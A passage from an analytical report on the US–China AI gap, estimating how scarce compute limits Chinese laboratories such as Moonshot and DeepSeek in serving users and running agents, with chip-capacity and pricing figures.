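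| Followers need less compute | The gap stays near seven months | It grows by two to four months for each doubling of the compute deficit |
| Chinese laboratories distil American models | The gap widens soon after they lose access | It narrows again if they build their own supply of data |
| American laboratories hold back their best models | The public gap jumps when they release them | It depends on release policy more than on chips |

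### Serving users and running agents

Scarce compute may limit what Chinese laboratories can offer customers before it affects their benchmark scores. A developer trains a model once but needs more compute to run it as usage grows. Processing a token takes about a third as many operations as training on one, so running K3 on 105 trillion tokens would take as much arithmetic as training it on 35 trillion. A service handling 10 trillion tokens a day would process 105 trillion in less than two weeks. Running a set of benchmarks takes a tiny fraction of that compute, so a laboratory can score well without being able to serve many people.

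There are already signs of this. Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions after K3's launch because it was short of compute, according to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. K3 was also expensive for a Chinese model. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) gives its price as $15 per million output tokens, compared with $4.40 for GLM-5.2 and $0.87 for DeepSeek V4.

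DeepSeek may soon face a similar limit. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate demand from its paying customers at 3–10 trillion tokens a day. They think its 16,000 Huawei chips could realistically process 11–17 trillion if most of the work went to V4 Flash, its smaller model, but only 3–5 trillion if all of it went to the larger V4 Pro. DeepSeek could therefore have enough chips to serve all these customers, but not to give them all its best model.

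Huawei's chips are better suited to running models than to training them. By the same estimates, one GB300 does the work of three to five Ascends when running models and eight to ten when training them. Chinese companies already tend to save their Nvidia chips for training and use Huawei's to serve customers. But the newest American chips are improving quickly at running agents. Epoch AI finds that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing power grew 2.6-fold. China gets few of these chips, so its deficit in running agents may be growing faster than its deficit measured in H100-equivalents.

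A shortage of agents could eventually slow AI research too. In April, Epoch AI thought the gains from using AI in research were perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. The model gap could then widen even if the compute gap stayed the same.
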